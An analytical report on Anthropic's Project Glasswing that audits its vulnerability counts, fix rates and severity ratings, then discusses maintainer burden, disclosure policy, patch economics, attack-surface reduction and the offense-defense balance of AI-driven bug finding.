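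The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that 33 organizations answered, according to Punto Informatico (2026), an Italian technology site. They averaged about 3,900 each. By May, most partners had found hundreds of serious flaws each, and the network company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs of all kinds. So a few very large companies may account for much of the total, but Anthropic's summary figures aren't detailed enough to confirm this.

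Punto Informatico also reports more than 9,300 patches, which would mean that about 6.9% of the roughly 134,500 flaws in the two totals had been repaired. The true rate is probably higher, because one patch can fix several flaws and because, as Todd points out in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, fewer than half of the partners in the survey disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

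Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, because so few partners answered the survey. It had about 50 partners in May, and according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine (2026) it later gave 150 more organizations access. If so, the 33 that answered were about a sixth of the total, and Anthropic's estimate would hold if the rest had found as much on average. But the rest may well have found less, because organizations that joined late had less time to search, and those with long lists of flaws may have been keener to answer.

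### Two audits of the public ledger

The open-source tally is easier to examine. Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 findings on its public dashboard as of November 2. People had checked 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 of those, or 94.2%, to be real. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws.

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry shows little more than a hash, a long number computed from the full report. Once the period of secrecy ends, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare the two. A match proves that nobody changed the report after the hash appeared, but not that the flaw is real or that Anthropic knew of it on the date in the ledger. Anthropic takes that date from its own records and may have computed the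 hash later.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, audited this ledger in September and again in November. VulnCheck sells data that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities deserve attention, so it benefits when people distrust raw counts. But Garrity calls AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws, and he uses public data, so others can repeat his calculations. The table shows the results of repeating them, with each share calculated from all findings. The last row adds the dashboard's own count of fixes.

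| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 (10.5%) | 7,349 (19.4%) |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 (0.8%) | 217 (0.6%) |
| Withdrawn | 245 (0.9%) | 419 (1.1%) |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 (under 0.1%) | 1,654 (4.4%) |
| Fixed, according to the dashboard | 421 (1.6%) | 629 (1.7%) |

**Fixes.** Garrity first noticed the conflict between the two counts of fixes in September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, while the main ledger had 82. For GitHub Security Advisories, notices that projects publish on the code-hosting site GitHub, the separate count was 49 and the ledger's was 77. Garrity suspected that AI had helped produce the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough.

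VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the November audit, nevertheless relies on the ledger's lower count. It reports 15 additional fixes since September and calls the result "a staggering failure". The dashboard shows 208 additional fixes over the same period. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the ledger's count is probably too low. Garrity himself has traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic's work, and a CVE record is usually published along with a fix.

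The denominator matters as much. The 217 fixes are 0.57% of all findings (Infosecurity Magazine's "less than 0.5%" is slightly too low), while the 629 fixes are 12.4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. The second figure is the fairer measure of what maintainers did, since they can't fix flaws they don't know about.

The fix rate is low even for the earlier reports. By November, maintainers had had the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 for more than five months, so the 90-day period no longer explains the delay. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in that group, about 60% of the group would still be unfixed. This estimate does not adjust for any reports that Anthropic later removed as duplicates.

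The November audit reports 1,654 duplicates in its text but 1,670 in its table, and only the smaller number is consistent with its other figures. Garrity took the increase in duplicates as confirmation of his September warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. This does happen, as he had found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

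Duplicates make up 22.5% of the ledger. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so Anthropic had been counting some flaws more than once. If repeats are anywhere near as common among the findings outside the ledger, the count of 37,966 is well above the number of distinct flaws.

The reports put a considerable burden on maintainers. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. Some were duplicates, so some maintainers evidently spent time reading about the same bug twice. The November dashboard lists only 3,225 because Anthropic no longer counts duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

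Garrity also doubts the true-positive rate of 94.2%, since the ledger has far more duplicates and withdrawals than fixes. Those counts are compatible with the rate, because Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real flaw as a true positive. However, the rate covers only the findings that outside firms checked, and 63% of the reports that maintainers had received by November had not been through this check.

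### Who decides that a flaw is serious

The ledger can hold severity ratings from the model, the outside firm and the maintainer for the same flaw. Garrity looked at the findings that both the model and the maintainer had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The outside firms seem to agree with the model much more often. In a comparison of 1,868 findings published by Anthropic, the firm and the model gave exactly the same rating 88% of the time. Of the 1,430 findings that the model rated high or critical, the firms also rated 1,373 (96%) high or critical. But they agreed with only 170 of the model's 302 critical ratings.

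This 96% is hard to reconcile with the May figures, in which the firms kept only 68.9% of the real flaws in the top two categories. The difference is more likely due to selection than to the model becoming better at grading. The comparison includes only findings that reached the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious ones, so a flaw that a firm downgraded to low may never have been included. In that case, the 96% would mostly result from Anthropic reporting the flaws on which the model and the firm agree.

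Maintainers' ratings can be wrong. A volunteer who knows how people use the guest book can judge the danger better than a stranger, but may also prefer not to announce a critical flaw in her own program. Anthropic notes that projects grade flaws by their own rules, which the model doesn't see when it rates them, so one project may rate a flaw critical that another would rate low. Still, maintainers decide what to repair first, and they rated only about half of these flaws high or critical. Anyone who publishes a headline count of high and critical flaws should therefore say whose ratings it uses.

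### Named flaws, and results at three projects

Individual flaws are better evidence than totals, because other people can examine them. One of the most serious was in wolfSSL, a software library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that devices use to identify websites, so an attacker could have set up a fake bank site that devices would accept as real. The maintainers fixed the flaw, and it has a CVE record. The dashboard's list of CVE records also includes flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems, the OpenSSL encryption library and the PostgreSQL database.

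The list had just over 90 records in early November, out of 230 assigned. An August episode of the podcast Open Source Security (2026), with Garrity as a guest, had discussed where all the Glasswing flaws were, since many should have become public by then. More than a third of the listed records concern three projects: wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. Several findings have two CVE records each, so counting the records doesn't give the number of findings.

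Firefox provides some of the best evidence from a single product. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. As the owner of the code, Mozilla confirmed all 271 flaws itself and shipped the fixes. The figure doesn't show how many of them an attacker could have used, or how many Mozilla's other tools would have caught in the following months.

Cloudflare's result is less certain. Cloudflare rated 400 of its 2,000 bugs high or critical, and its staff considered the model's rate of false alarms better than human testers'. Anthropic reports this judgment but gives neither rate. The evidence from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, is indirect too. Anthropic says the company's latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and SecurityWeek reports that Mythos helped the company find dozens of flaws.

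The results at cURL were much weaker. Daniel Stenberg's team examined its first five findings from Mythos and judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real vulnerability. The project later received 45 reports through OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October. Maintainers who sign up get the model's findings directly and check them themselves.

By early November, the project had published 34 of the 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, the cURL team had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. The team had therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 reports it had assessed. If it confirms the other nine, the share will be 44% of the 34 published.

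Both figures are far below Anthropic's 94.2%, for several possible reasons. No outside firm had filtered these reports. Stenberg's team also applies a stricter standard than the firms do, rejecting real bugs that aren't security problems. And people have searched cURL's code very thoroughly, so few easy flaws are left and a larger share of the model's findings will be wrong. One project's results don't establish what happens at 680 others. But the cURL reports better represent what a maintainer gets from the unfiltered model, and Anthropic is moving toward sending more findings without filtering them first. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Anthropic as saying it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings."

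### Whether other models do as well

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move." He says the press has uncritically repeated the claim that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, which he says is "just not true." He also finds something "fishy" in the data, because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details.

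The objection to secrecy has some merit, although publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. The claim about other models is harder to assess. Schneier cites no test, and one of his readers, Chris Drake, replied that nobody could make the claim without data that Anthropic had not released. Nobody could make the opposite claim without that data either.

Other models can find real flaws too. Claude Opus 4.6 found the 500-odd serious flaws that Anthropic reported early in 2026, and each passed internal and external review before disclosure, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic writes that many generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, and that customers had used one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

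It is less clear whether those models would find as many flaws in the same code. Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This suggests Mythos is better at finding flaws, especially since Mozilla had presumably already fixed some of the easier ones that Opus found. But the comparison was not controlled, because the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have used more time and computing power for the second search.

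Exploiting flaws is a different skill from finding them. If Schneier meant his claim to cover exploitation, the evidence from May goes against it, because Mythos Preview was far ahead of every public model on ExploitBench. That lead probably didn't last, judging by OpenAI's later results with GPT-6 Cyber. Schneier's claim may therefore have been wrong about exploitation in June but closer to the truth by the end of the year.

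A fair replication would give several models the same old version of a program and the same budget, then have reviewers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them. Anthropic's ledger makes part of this possible because each published report identifies the exact version of the code that the model searched. Other researchers can run a different model on that version and see whether it finds the same flaw, though they would have to use a model whose training ended before the flaw became public. The test would also be biased toward Anthropic's models, because it would include only flaws that they had found.

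### What a trustworthy report would state

Suppose the guest book's maintainer and 39 others let a company search their programs with a model. A good summary of the results might be as short as this:

> The model produced 200 findings, and 160 were left after we removed repeats. Outside reviewers picked 50 of these at random and judged 40 to be real. Five of the 40 were already known, and we reported the other 35. The maintainers accepted 28 as vulnerabilities and rated 9 of those high or critical. After 90 days they had fixed 20. The search cost $8,000. An ordinary fuzzer run on the same programs found 6 of the 28.

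Because the reviewers picked at random, a reader can estimate that between about 95 and 130 of the 160 findings are both real and new. The reader can also see that the maintainers rejected a fifth of what the reviewers had approved, and that the fuzzer would have missed 22 of the vulnerabilities. The summary has already described the group each number refers to, so the reader knows which total to divide it by.

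Anthropic's open-source dashboard already provides some of this. It separates checked findings from unchecked ones, defines its terms and shows how far the firms agreed with the model. To meet the standard of the invented summary, Anthropic would also have to explain how the firms choose what to check, remove duplicates before announcing a total, and reconcile the 217 fixes in the ledger with the 629 on the dashboard. Publishing the cost of the whole search and a comparison with older tools would help readers judge how much the model added.

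The claim about partners is much further from that standard. To improve it, Anthropic could publish the definition of "verified" that it gave the 33 organizations, the range of their totals, and a repair rate for only the organizations that disclosed their patches, none of which would expose an unpatched flaw. An outside auditor could then examine a random sample of the partners' records in confidence and publish the share it could confirm.

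## Reporting and repairing the flaws that are found

When a model finds the guest book's missing check, the library's visitors are not yet any safer. Someone still has to confirm the flaw and tell the maintainer, the maintainer has to release a fixed version, and each library has to install it. A faster model shortens only the search, so if the people who do the rest are already busy, their backlog grows.

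Anthropic's dashboard shows two such queues as of November 2, the first at Anthropic itself. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after passing this check. Some of the other 4,147 were already known or may have reached maintainers by another route, but Anthropic says there are many real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

Reports wait in a second queue at the software projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports (71%) and fixed 629 of the flaws. A response may mean only that somebody opened the email, but most reports received one, so much of the delay comes after a maintainer knows about the flaw.

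Finding flaws has meanwhile become much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' success rate on CyberGym, the test built on known flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% this year. Human review now limits how fast Anthropic can report flaws, but faster review alone probably wouldn't lead to many more repairs, because the reports would then wait for maintainers to handle them.

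### Deadlines made for single reports

By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The 90-day limit keeps the software's maker from ignoring the report, and the 45 days after a patch give users time to update. The table shows how Anthropic applies this convention in its policy *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2026.

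| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | Publish after 90 days, or once a patch is out |
| The maintainer is close to a fix on day 90 | Allow 14 more days on request |
| Attackers are already using a critical flaw | Seek a patch or other protection within 7 days, with up to 7 more |
| No reply within 30 days | Bring in an outside coordinator and keep to the deadline |
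| A patch is out | Wait 45 days before publishing full technical details |

These limits work well for one report at a time. Suppose the guest book's maintainer receives 20 serious reports on the same day, and each flaw takes her two weeks to fix. By day 90 she has fixed six, and the extension gives her time to fix a seventh. The finder then has to publish 13 unfixed flaws or ignore its own deadline.

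Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is realistic, but it may be too low because it covers only completed repairs. It leaves out slow repairs that were still unfinished, and most repairs were unfinished at the time.

In June, VulnCheck counted ten of Anthropic's findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without being published, and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. VulnCheck also thought Anthropic's policy contradicted itself, and quoted the passage about publishing after 90 days or once a patch is out. That passage does seem to conflict with the 45-day wait, though the two are compatible if the passage refers to a basic notice and the wait applies to full technical details. Anthropic doesn't spell this out. Holding back the details of an unfixed flaw is defensible, but makers have less reason to meet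 a deadline once they learn that nobody enforces it.

Anthropic also promises to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. This eases the load on maintainers, but it moves the backlog to Anthropic without shortening it. The flaws Anthropic hasn't yet reported stay unfixed, and somebody else may find them.

### What maintainers want

A convincing report takes hours to deal with even when it is wrong. The maintainer has to work out whether an outsider controls the relevant data, which versions have the fault, and whether a fix would break something else. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that a company can budget for this time, while many open-source maintainers do the work at night and on weekends.

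The number of security reports has grown quickly. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the lead developer of cURL says the rate of reports has doubled in a year. The Council describes maintainers and companies as near the edge of their capacity. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were also near capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

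Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, have had to adapt. They made sense when finding a flaw took rare skill, but a model can now produce plausible reports for very little money. cURL stopped paying for reports, while Google increased its payouts by over 40% in 2025, to more than $17 million, then changed its reward amounts for Android and Chrome in April 2026. Pesoli and colleagues expect programs to pay less for a report of a suspected flaw alone and more for one that includes a reliable demonstration, a test and a proposed patch.

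Some projects want more reports, even if fewer checks are done before they are sent. While Anthropic was validating its first Firefox bug, its model found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to send all their findings in bulk without validating each one. Unlike the guest book's maintainer, Mozilla has engineers and testing systems that can sort through them.

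Anthropic built OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers unchecked findings, for projects like Mozilla's. Each report contains an explanation, steps to reproduce the fault and, where possible, a fix. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company's warning that reports may be "incorrect or invalid". They can also overstate severity or be wrong about a project's security assumptions.

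Joining Anthropic's scanning service is optional, which is the company's answer to the complaint that it has solved its own shortage of reviewers by handing the reviewing to volunteers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. Members can pause the reports or leave, and they can set which inputs the scanner treats as untrusted and how it rates severity. Unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline, though one may begin if Anthropic later validates a finding through its usual process.

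Some maintainers are pleased with the AI reports they receive. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), says AI reports were "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's, including raw model output, are as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He particularly values a working exploit because it lets an engineer verify the flaw right away. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports 116 applications for the scans by launch, so there is demand.

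Before the launch, outside testers examined 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. By Anthropic's account, 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. These results are far better than what cURL's developers found in the scanner's reports on their code. However, the testers judged whether a finding was fit to report, while cURL's team judged whether it was a vulnerability under the project's own rules. A maintainer deciding whether to join should probably expect a result between the two and ask for a small batch first.

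### Who pays at each step

*Bugonomics* is a name for the economics of finding and fixing flaws. Pesoli and colleagues, two of whom work at the security company Bynario, divide the total cost of a search into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

The table explains the terms and applies them to the two kinds of report that Anthropic sends.

| Cost | What the money or time buys | Who bears it for a checked report | Who bears it for an unchecked report |
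|---|---|---|---|
| C_G, generation | The model's search | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| C_V, validation | Confirming that the flaw is real and new | Anthropic, through outside firms | The maintainer |
| C_I, impact | Showing what an attacker could do | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic in part, then the maintainer |
| C_R, remediation | Preparing tests and a proposed patch | Anthropic where it can, otherwise the maintainer | The same |
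| C_T, triage | Setting priorities, reviewing the patch and releasing it | The maintainer | The maintainer |

To get the cost of one accepted fix, they leave out C_I and divide the remaining costs by the number of real vulnerabilities. Suppose a model produces 100 findings about library software for $2,000. A person checks each one in an hour, at $100 an hour, which adds $10,000. Twenty findings are real. Preparing their fixes costs $4,000 and the maintainers' review costs $6,000, so the total is $22,000, or $1,100 per fix. Better accuracy would save more than a cheaper model. If the model were free, a fix would still cost $1,000, but if 40 of the 100 findings were real, and each fix cost the same to prepare and review, a fix would cost $800.

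Real figures are incomplete but support the same conclusion. Anthropic's $20,000 search of OpenBSD produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, each cost at most $417 to $833 to find, before anyone checked it. In an earlier project, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the other 90 were also real bugs, but Mozilla still had to process about five reports for every vulnerability.

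Nobody has published how long people spent on each report. Pesoli and colleagues assume half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, which comes to between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. They present this range as a check on how much the assumptions matter, but it still shows that people's time can easily cost as much as the model.

In their view, an organization that searches for flaws in the open-source software it depends on should pay for validation and for preparing the fix as well as for the search. Maintainers would receive a tested patch and do only the final review. Success would be measured by accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time. OSS Scanner only partly fits this proposal, because Anthropic pays for the search and often drafts a fix but leaves validation to the project. That arrangement may be reasonable for OpenSSL, but it would work poorly for a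 volunteer with three free hours a week.

### Patches written by AI

If models could also write the patches, maintainers might have much less work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched real open-source programs without human help. The organizers had planted flaws in the programs, so they knew what the systems should find.

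By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task attempted, which is roughly what Pesoli and colleagues assume for one hour of an expert's time. The cost per successful patch could be higher.

The organizers checked patches mainly with automated tests, which can miss an incomplete fix, such as a patch that makes a guest book refuse only messages whose stated length is exactly 500 characters. Planted flaws may also be easier to repair than old flaws with many other parts of a program built around them.

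AI-written patches are now in commercial use. Companies used one such service, Claude Security, for the 2,100 repairs they made with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says this went faster than its open-source program largely because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the model drafts a patch for each validated finding and a person must approve it. Customers therefore accepted the patches counted in the total, but the total doesn't measure how many of them closed the flaw completely or how long the approvals took.

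Approving patches can become the next bottleneck. A security fix may change how a program handles errors or which older files it can open, and someone has to decide whether users can accept that. Pesoli and colleagues note that a maintainer can review one such change by hand but would struggle to understand a hundred. They recommend that each patch come with an explanation of which assumption it changes and why the old one was unsafe, along with a test and a list of what might break. This lets a maintainer judge a patch much faster, provided the explanation is true.

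Mozilla automated the whole process for Firefox by connecting Mythos Preview to its existing fuzzing systems and adding software to remove duplicates, track bugs and validate patches. Of the 271 flaws this found, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Few open-source projects have similar resources, so Mozilla's pace is a poor guide to what others can manage.

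### Closing off code instead of hunting flaws

A project can also make its software safer without finding any particular vulnerability. Suppose no library uses the guest book's feature for displaying photos, but the photo code still processes anything a stranger sends, which exposes any flaw in it to attack. If the maintainer blocks access to the feature, she protects visitors from all its flaws, including those nobody has found. Engineers call this reducing the *attack surface*, the parts of a program that an attacker can reach.

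*Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) gives Anthropic's case for limiting access to flawed code. Rohlf argues that fixing flaws one by one "scales poorly" because even a critical fix reveals nothing about the flaws that remain. Limiting access leaves those flaws in place but makes them harder to reach.

Anthropic used its models to look for security issues in 25 open-source projects with more than five million lines of code. The models listed over 17,000 configuration options, of which 3,842 concerned security, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports 493 issues in all. Eleven of the projects are meant to require a login, and all eleven had code that could mistakenly be reached without one.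 Anthropic says these exposures weren't immediately exploitable on their own.

Some of the most significant results involved settings that interfere with each other. The models found 162 combinations that weaken or confuse security and that the software accepts without a warning or explanation. In 94 of these, a protection silently stops working. One program could stop requiring visitors to prove their identity with a certificate, without the administrator seeing any sign of it. The conflicting options had been there for 21 years.

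The longest example concerns OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely. OpenSSH contained about 4,500 lines of experimental encryption code that strangers could reach even on machines where an administrator had excluded that method. Anthropic told the maintainers and supplied patches. Version 10.5 ran its check for excluded methods earlier, but the model then found two ways around the new check, which version 10.6 closed. The amount of code that a stranger can reach in a standard build fell by about a fifth.

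The OpenSSH case also shows that the first version of a patch can be incomplete even when an AI developer and the maintainers of a very carefully written program have worked on it. The model helped by attacking the repaired program again, a step any project could add to its own review.

*Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Halvar Flake, a security researcher outside Anthropic, as saying that "attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." Mozilla's experience with Firefox offers some independent support. Its engineers noticed in their logs that models kept trying one kind of escape and failing, because an earlier change to the browser's design had blocked it.

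The size of the benefit is uncertain. Anthropic measured reachable code, and a fifth less code doesn't necessarily mean a fifth fewer usable flaws. The method can't close off anything that users need, such as the guest book's message form. It also creates work, with 493 issues across 25 projects, or about 20 per project. To limit the risk of breaking something, the model compares the changed program with the original and proposes a change to the defaults only if all test results are identical. A person has to review any change that could affect other configurations. For an overloaded project, blocking one feature may still be a better use of time than patching one flaw.

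### Getting fixes installed

The 629 repairs on Anthropic's dashboard are patches that have been released, and Anthropic notes that they may not be widely installed. Browsers largely update themselves, but hospitals and factories often test an update before installing it, because a failed one can stop their equipment.

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* tracked known flaws in the devices that connect an organization's network to the internet, which are particularly exposed to attack. Organizations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and the median time to fix them was 32 days. Attackers often need much less time. VulnCheck identified 884 vulnerabilities whose first known exploitation came to light in 2025. Pesoli and colleagues cite its finding that attackers exploited 29% of them on or before the day the CVE record appeared. Installing the patches for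 those flaws promptly would have been too late for the first victims, but it could still have protected others.

Organizations don't have to install every patch equally quickly. Only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 were confirmed as exploited by the end of that year. An organization that could identify these in advance and patch them first would be much better protected than one that installed updates in the order they arrived. Anthropic advises organizations to test and install patches faster, but also to rely on measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as safer default settings and two-factor authentication.

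### Public records and legal duties

To choose well, an administrator has to know which flaws exist and which products have them. Of the 75 serious flaws that maintainers had fixed by May, only 65 had a public advisory. An administrator whose software has one of the other ten may mistake the fix for a routine update and leave it for later.

The CVE program can handle many more records than it once did because it lets several hundred organizations assign numbers for their own products. It published about 40,000 records in 2024. Anthropic's open-source work had produced 230 records by November, less than 1% of that total. Its 37,966 unsorted findings nearly equal the 2024 total, but most will never become records. Even so, several developers running searches of this size could add a lot to the program's load.

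The CVE program's funding has also been insecure. In April 2025, the US government's contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the program, came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it by 11 months.

Staff at the National Vulnerability Database add severity ratings and lists of affected products to its records. In February 2024 they fell behind, and a large backlog built up. Many security tools rely on these additions, so a flaw without them can be public for weeks before a company's scanner matches it to one of the company's machines.

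The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts some of these responsibilities into law for makers of software and connected devices. Under the text adopted in 2024, the reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

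These duties concern flaws that attackers are already using, so a company that receives 500 findings from a model doesn't have to report them all to the government. The Act's main requirements are more relevant to such a list. From December 2027, makers will have to deal with vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates, in most cases for at least five years. Volunteers who publish software non-commercially are largely exempt.

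The Act also addresses the imbalance between companies and the volunteers whose code they use. A maker that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product will have to tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. If a company sold a library system with the guest book built in, and its engineers added the missing check to their own copy, the company would have to report the flaw to the guest book's maintainer and send her the patch. This would save her from writing the patch herself, though she would still have to review it.

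## Why cheaper discovery can favor defenders or attackers

A law can oblige a company to send its patch to the guest book's maintainer, but once she publishes the patch, attackers can read it too and learn where the flaw is. Some libraries will take weeks to install the patch. If no attacker would have found the flaw otherwise, the libraries' visitors might have been safer if nobody had looked for it. Security researchers argued about this long before AI models could search code.

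### An old argument against looking

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper from 2004, considered a researcher who can report a new flaw or keep quiet about it. A report leads to a fix and a public notice, and attackers then break into machines that lack the fix. Rescorla called the cost of these attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless attackers find the flaw themselves, which has a probability of p_r. In that case they exploit it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the public phase begins anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected cost only if

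p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the public attacks do 100 units of damage and the secret ones do 25, reporting makes sense only if attackers are more than 80% likely to find the flaw on their own. Rescorla expected the secret attacks to do less damage because few attackers would know about the flaw and heavy use would soon reveal it.

Rescorla then tried to estimate p_r from how quickly searching depletes a program's flaws. If a program has a limited number, researchers should find fewer over time, and someone else is fairly likely to find any given one. If the rate of discovery never falls, the supply must be so large that two people will rarely find the same flaw. He examined 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government index and saw no clear decline. Under the interpretation most favorable to searching, half of the flaws were found in about 2.5 years, though another passage of the paper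 gives 3.5.

Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, people would rather suffer the harm later than now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, finding flaws would be worthwhile only if a flaw that attackers find first did at least 12% more harm than one that a researcher reports. At a rate of 12%, the difference would have to be at least 52%. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into finding flaws, though he allowed that research on finding them automatically might still be worthwhile.

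In 2005, Ozment argued in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that people often find the same flaw independently and that searching may well use up the supply of flaws. His analysis suggested that the OpenBSD operating system was running out of old flaws. A larger study he co-wrote in 2006 found that the decline started later and was slower than he had thought, so searching may pay off only after years of work.

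Some practitioners disputed Rescorla's argument based on their own experience. In a mailing-list thread also called *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, one subscriber wrote that the bugs he found were very often ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) answered that nobody had studied this enough.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The *rediscovery rate* is the chance that someone else independently finds the same vulnerability in a given period. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND used a small private collection of zero-days and their exploits. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, used records of flaws in four software projects, most of them rated high or critical.

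| Source of the flaws | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | Flaws that others made public within a year | 5.76% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | Flaws that at least two parties reported | 10.8% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | The same | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | The same | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | The same | 3.5% |

Across the four projects, more than one person or group found 340 of 2,679 flaws (12.7%). In RAND's collection, according to CyberScoop, the share was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

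The studies measured different things. RAND started from flaws that experts had turned into working exploits and kept secret, which were probably harder to find than the average flaw in a browser's bug tracker. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the rate as the share that others discovered *and disclosed*, so it excludes any flaw that a foreign intelligence service also found but kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point and adds that RAND's collection may not be typical.

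Herr and his co-authors could count a second finder only until the fix came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. This makes their rediscovery rates too low. For example, OpenSSL's records credit one group with finding the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, although press reports show that two groups found it within days of each other. Other errors can push the rates too high, because some bounty hunters submit the same flaw under several names, and finders who follow each other's work are not really independent. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reported that the first version of the study put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. The researchers lowered their figures for Chrome and Firefox after they discovered that Google's testing system had generated many of the Chrome duplicates.

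Both studies predate AI models that can search code, and such models could raise the rate considerably. Herr and colleagues point out that malicious people are more likely to use a tool when it is widely available. Two people who run the same model on the same files will probably find many of the same flaws. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are slight evidence of this, but they don't establish a rate, and nobody knows how many of the other flaws Anthropic found have also been found by attackers.

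### When both sides search harder

Even if AI makes software flaws easier for everyone to find, it may help one side more than the other. The offense–defense balance describes whether a change in technology helps attackers or defenders more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models invasions and cyberattacks through software flaws. In these models, growing investment by both sides favors attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels.

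A simple calculation (not theirs) shows how this can happen. Suppose the guest book has ten flaws and defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the ones defenders missed. If each side has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, attackers have 0.9 usable flaws on average. The average rises to 2.5 if the chance is 50%, then falls back to 0.9 at 90% because defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

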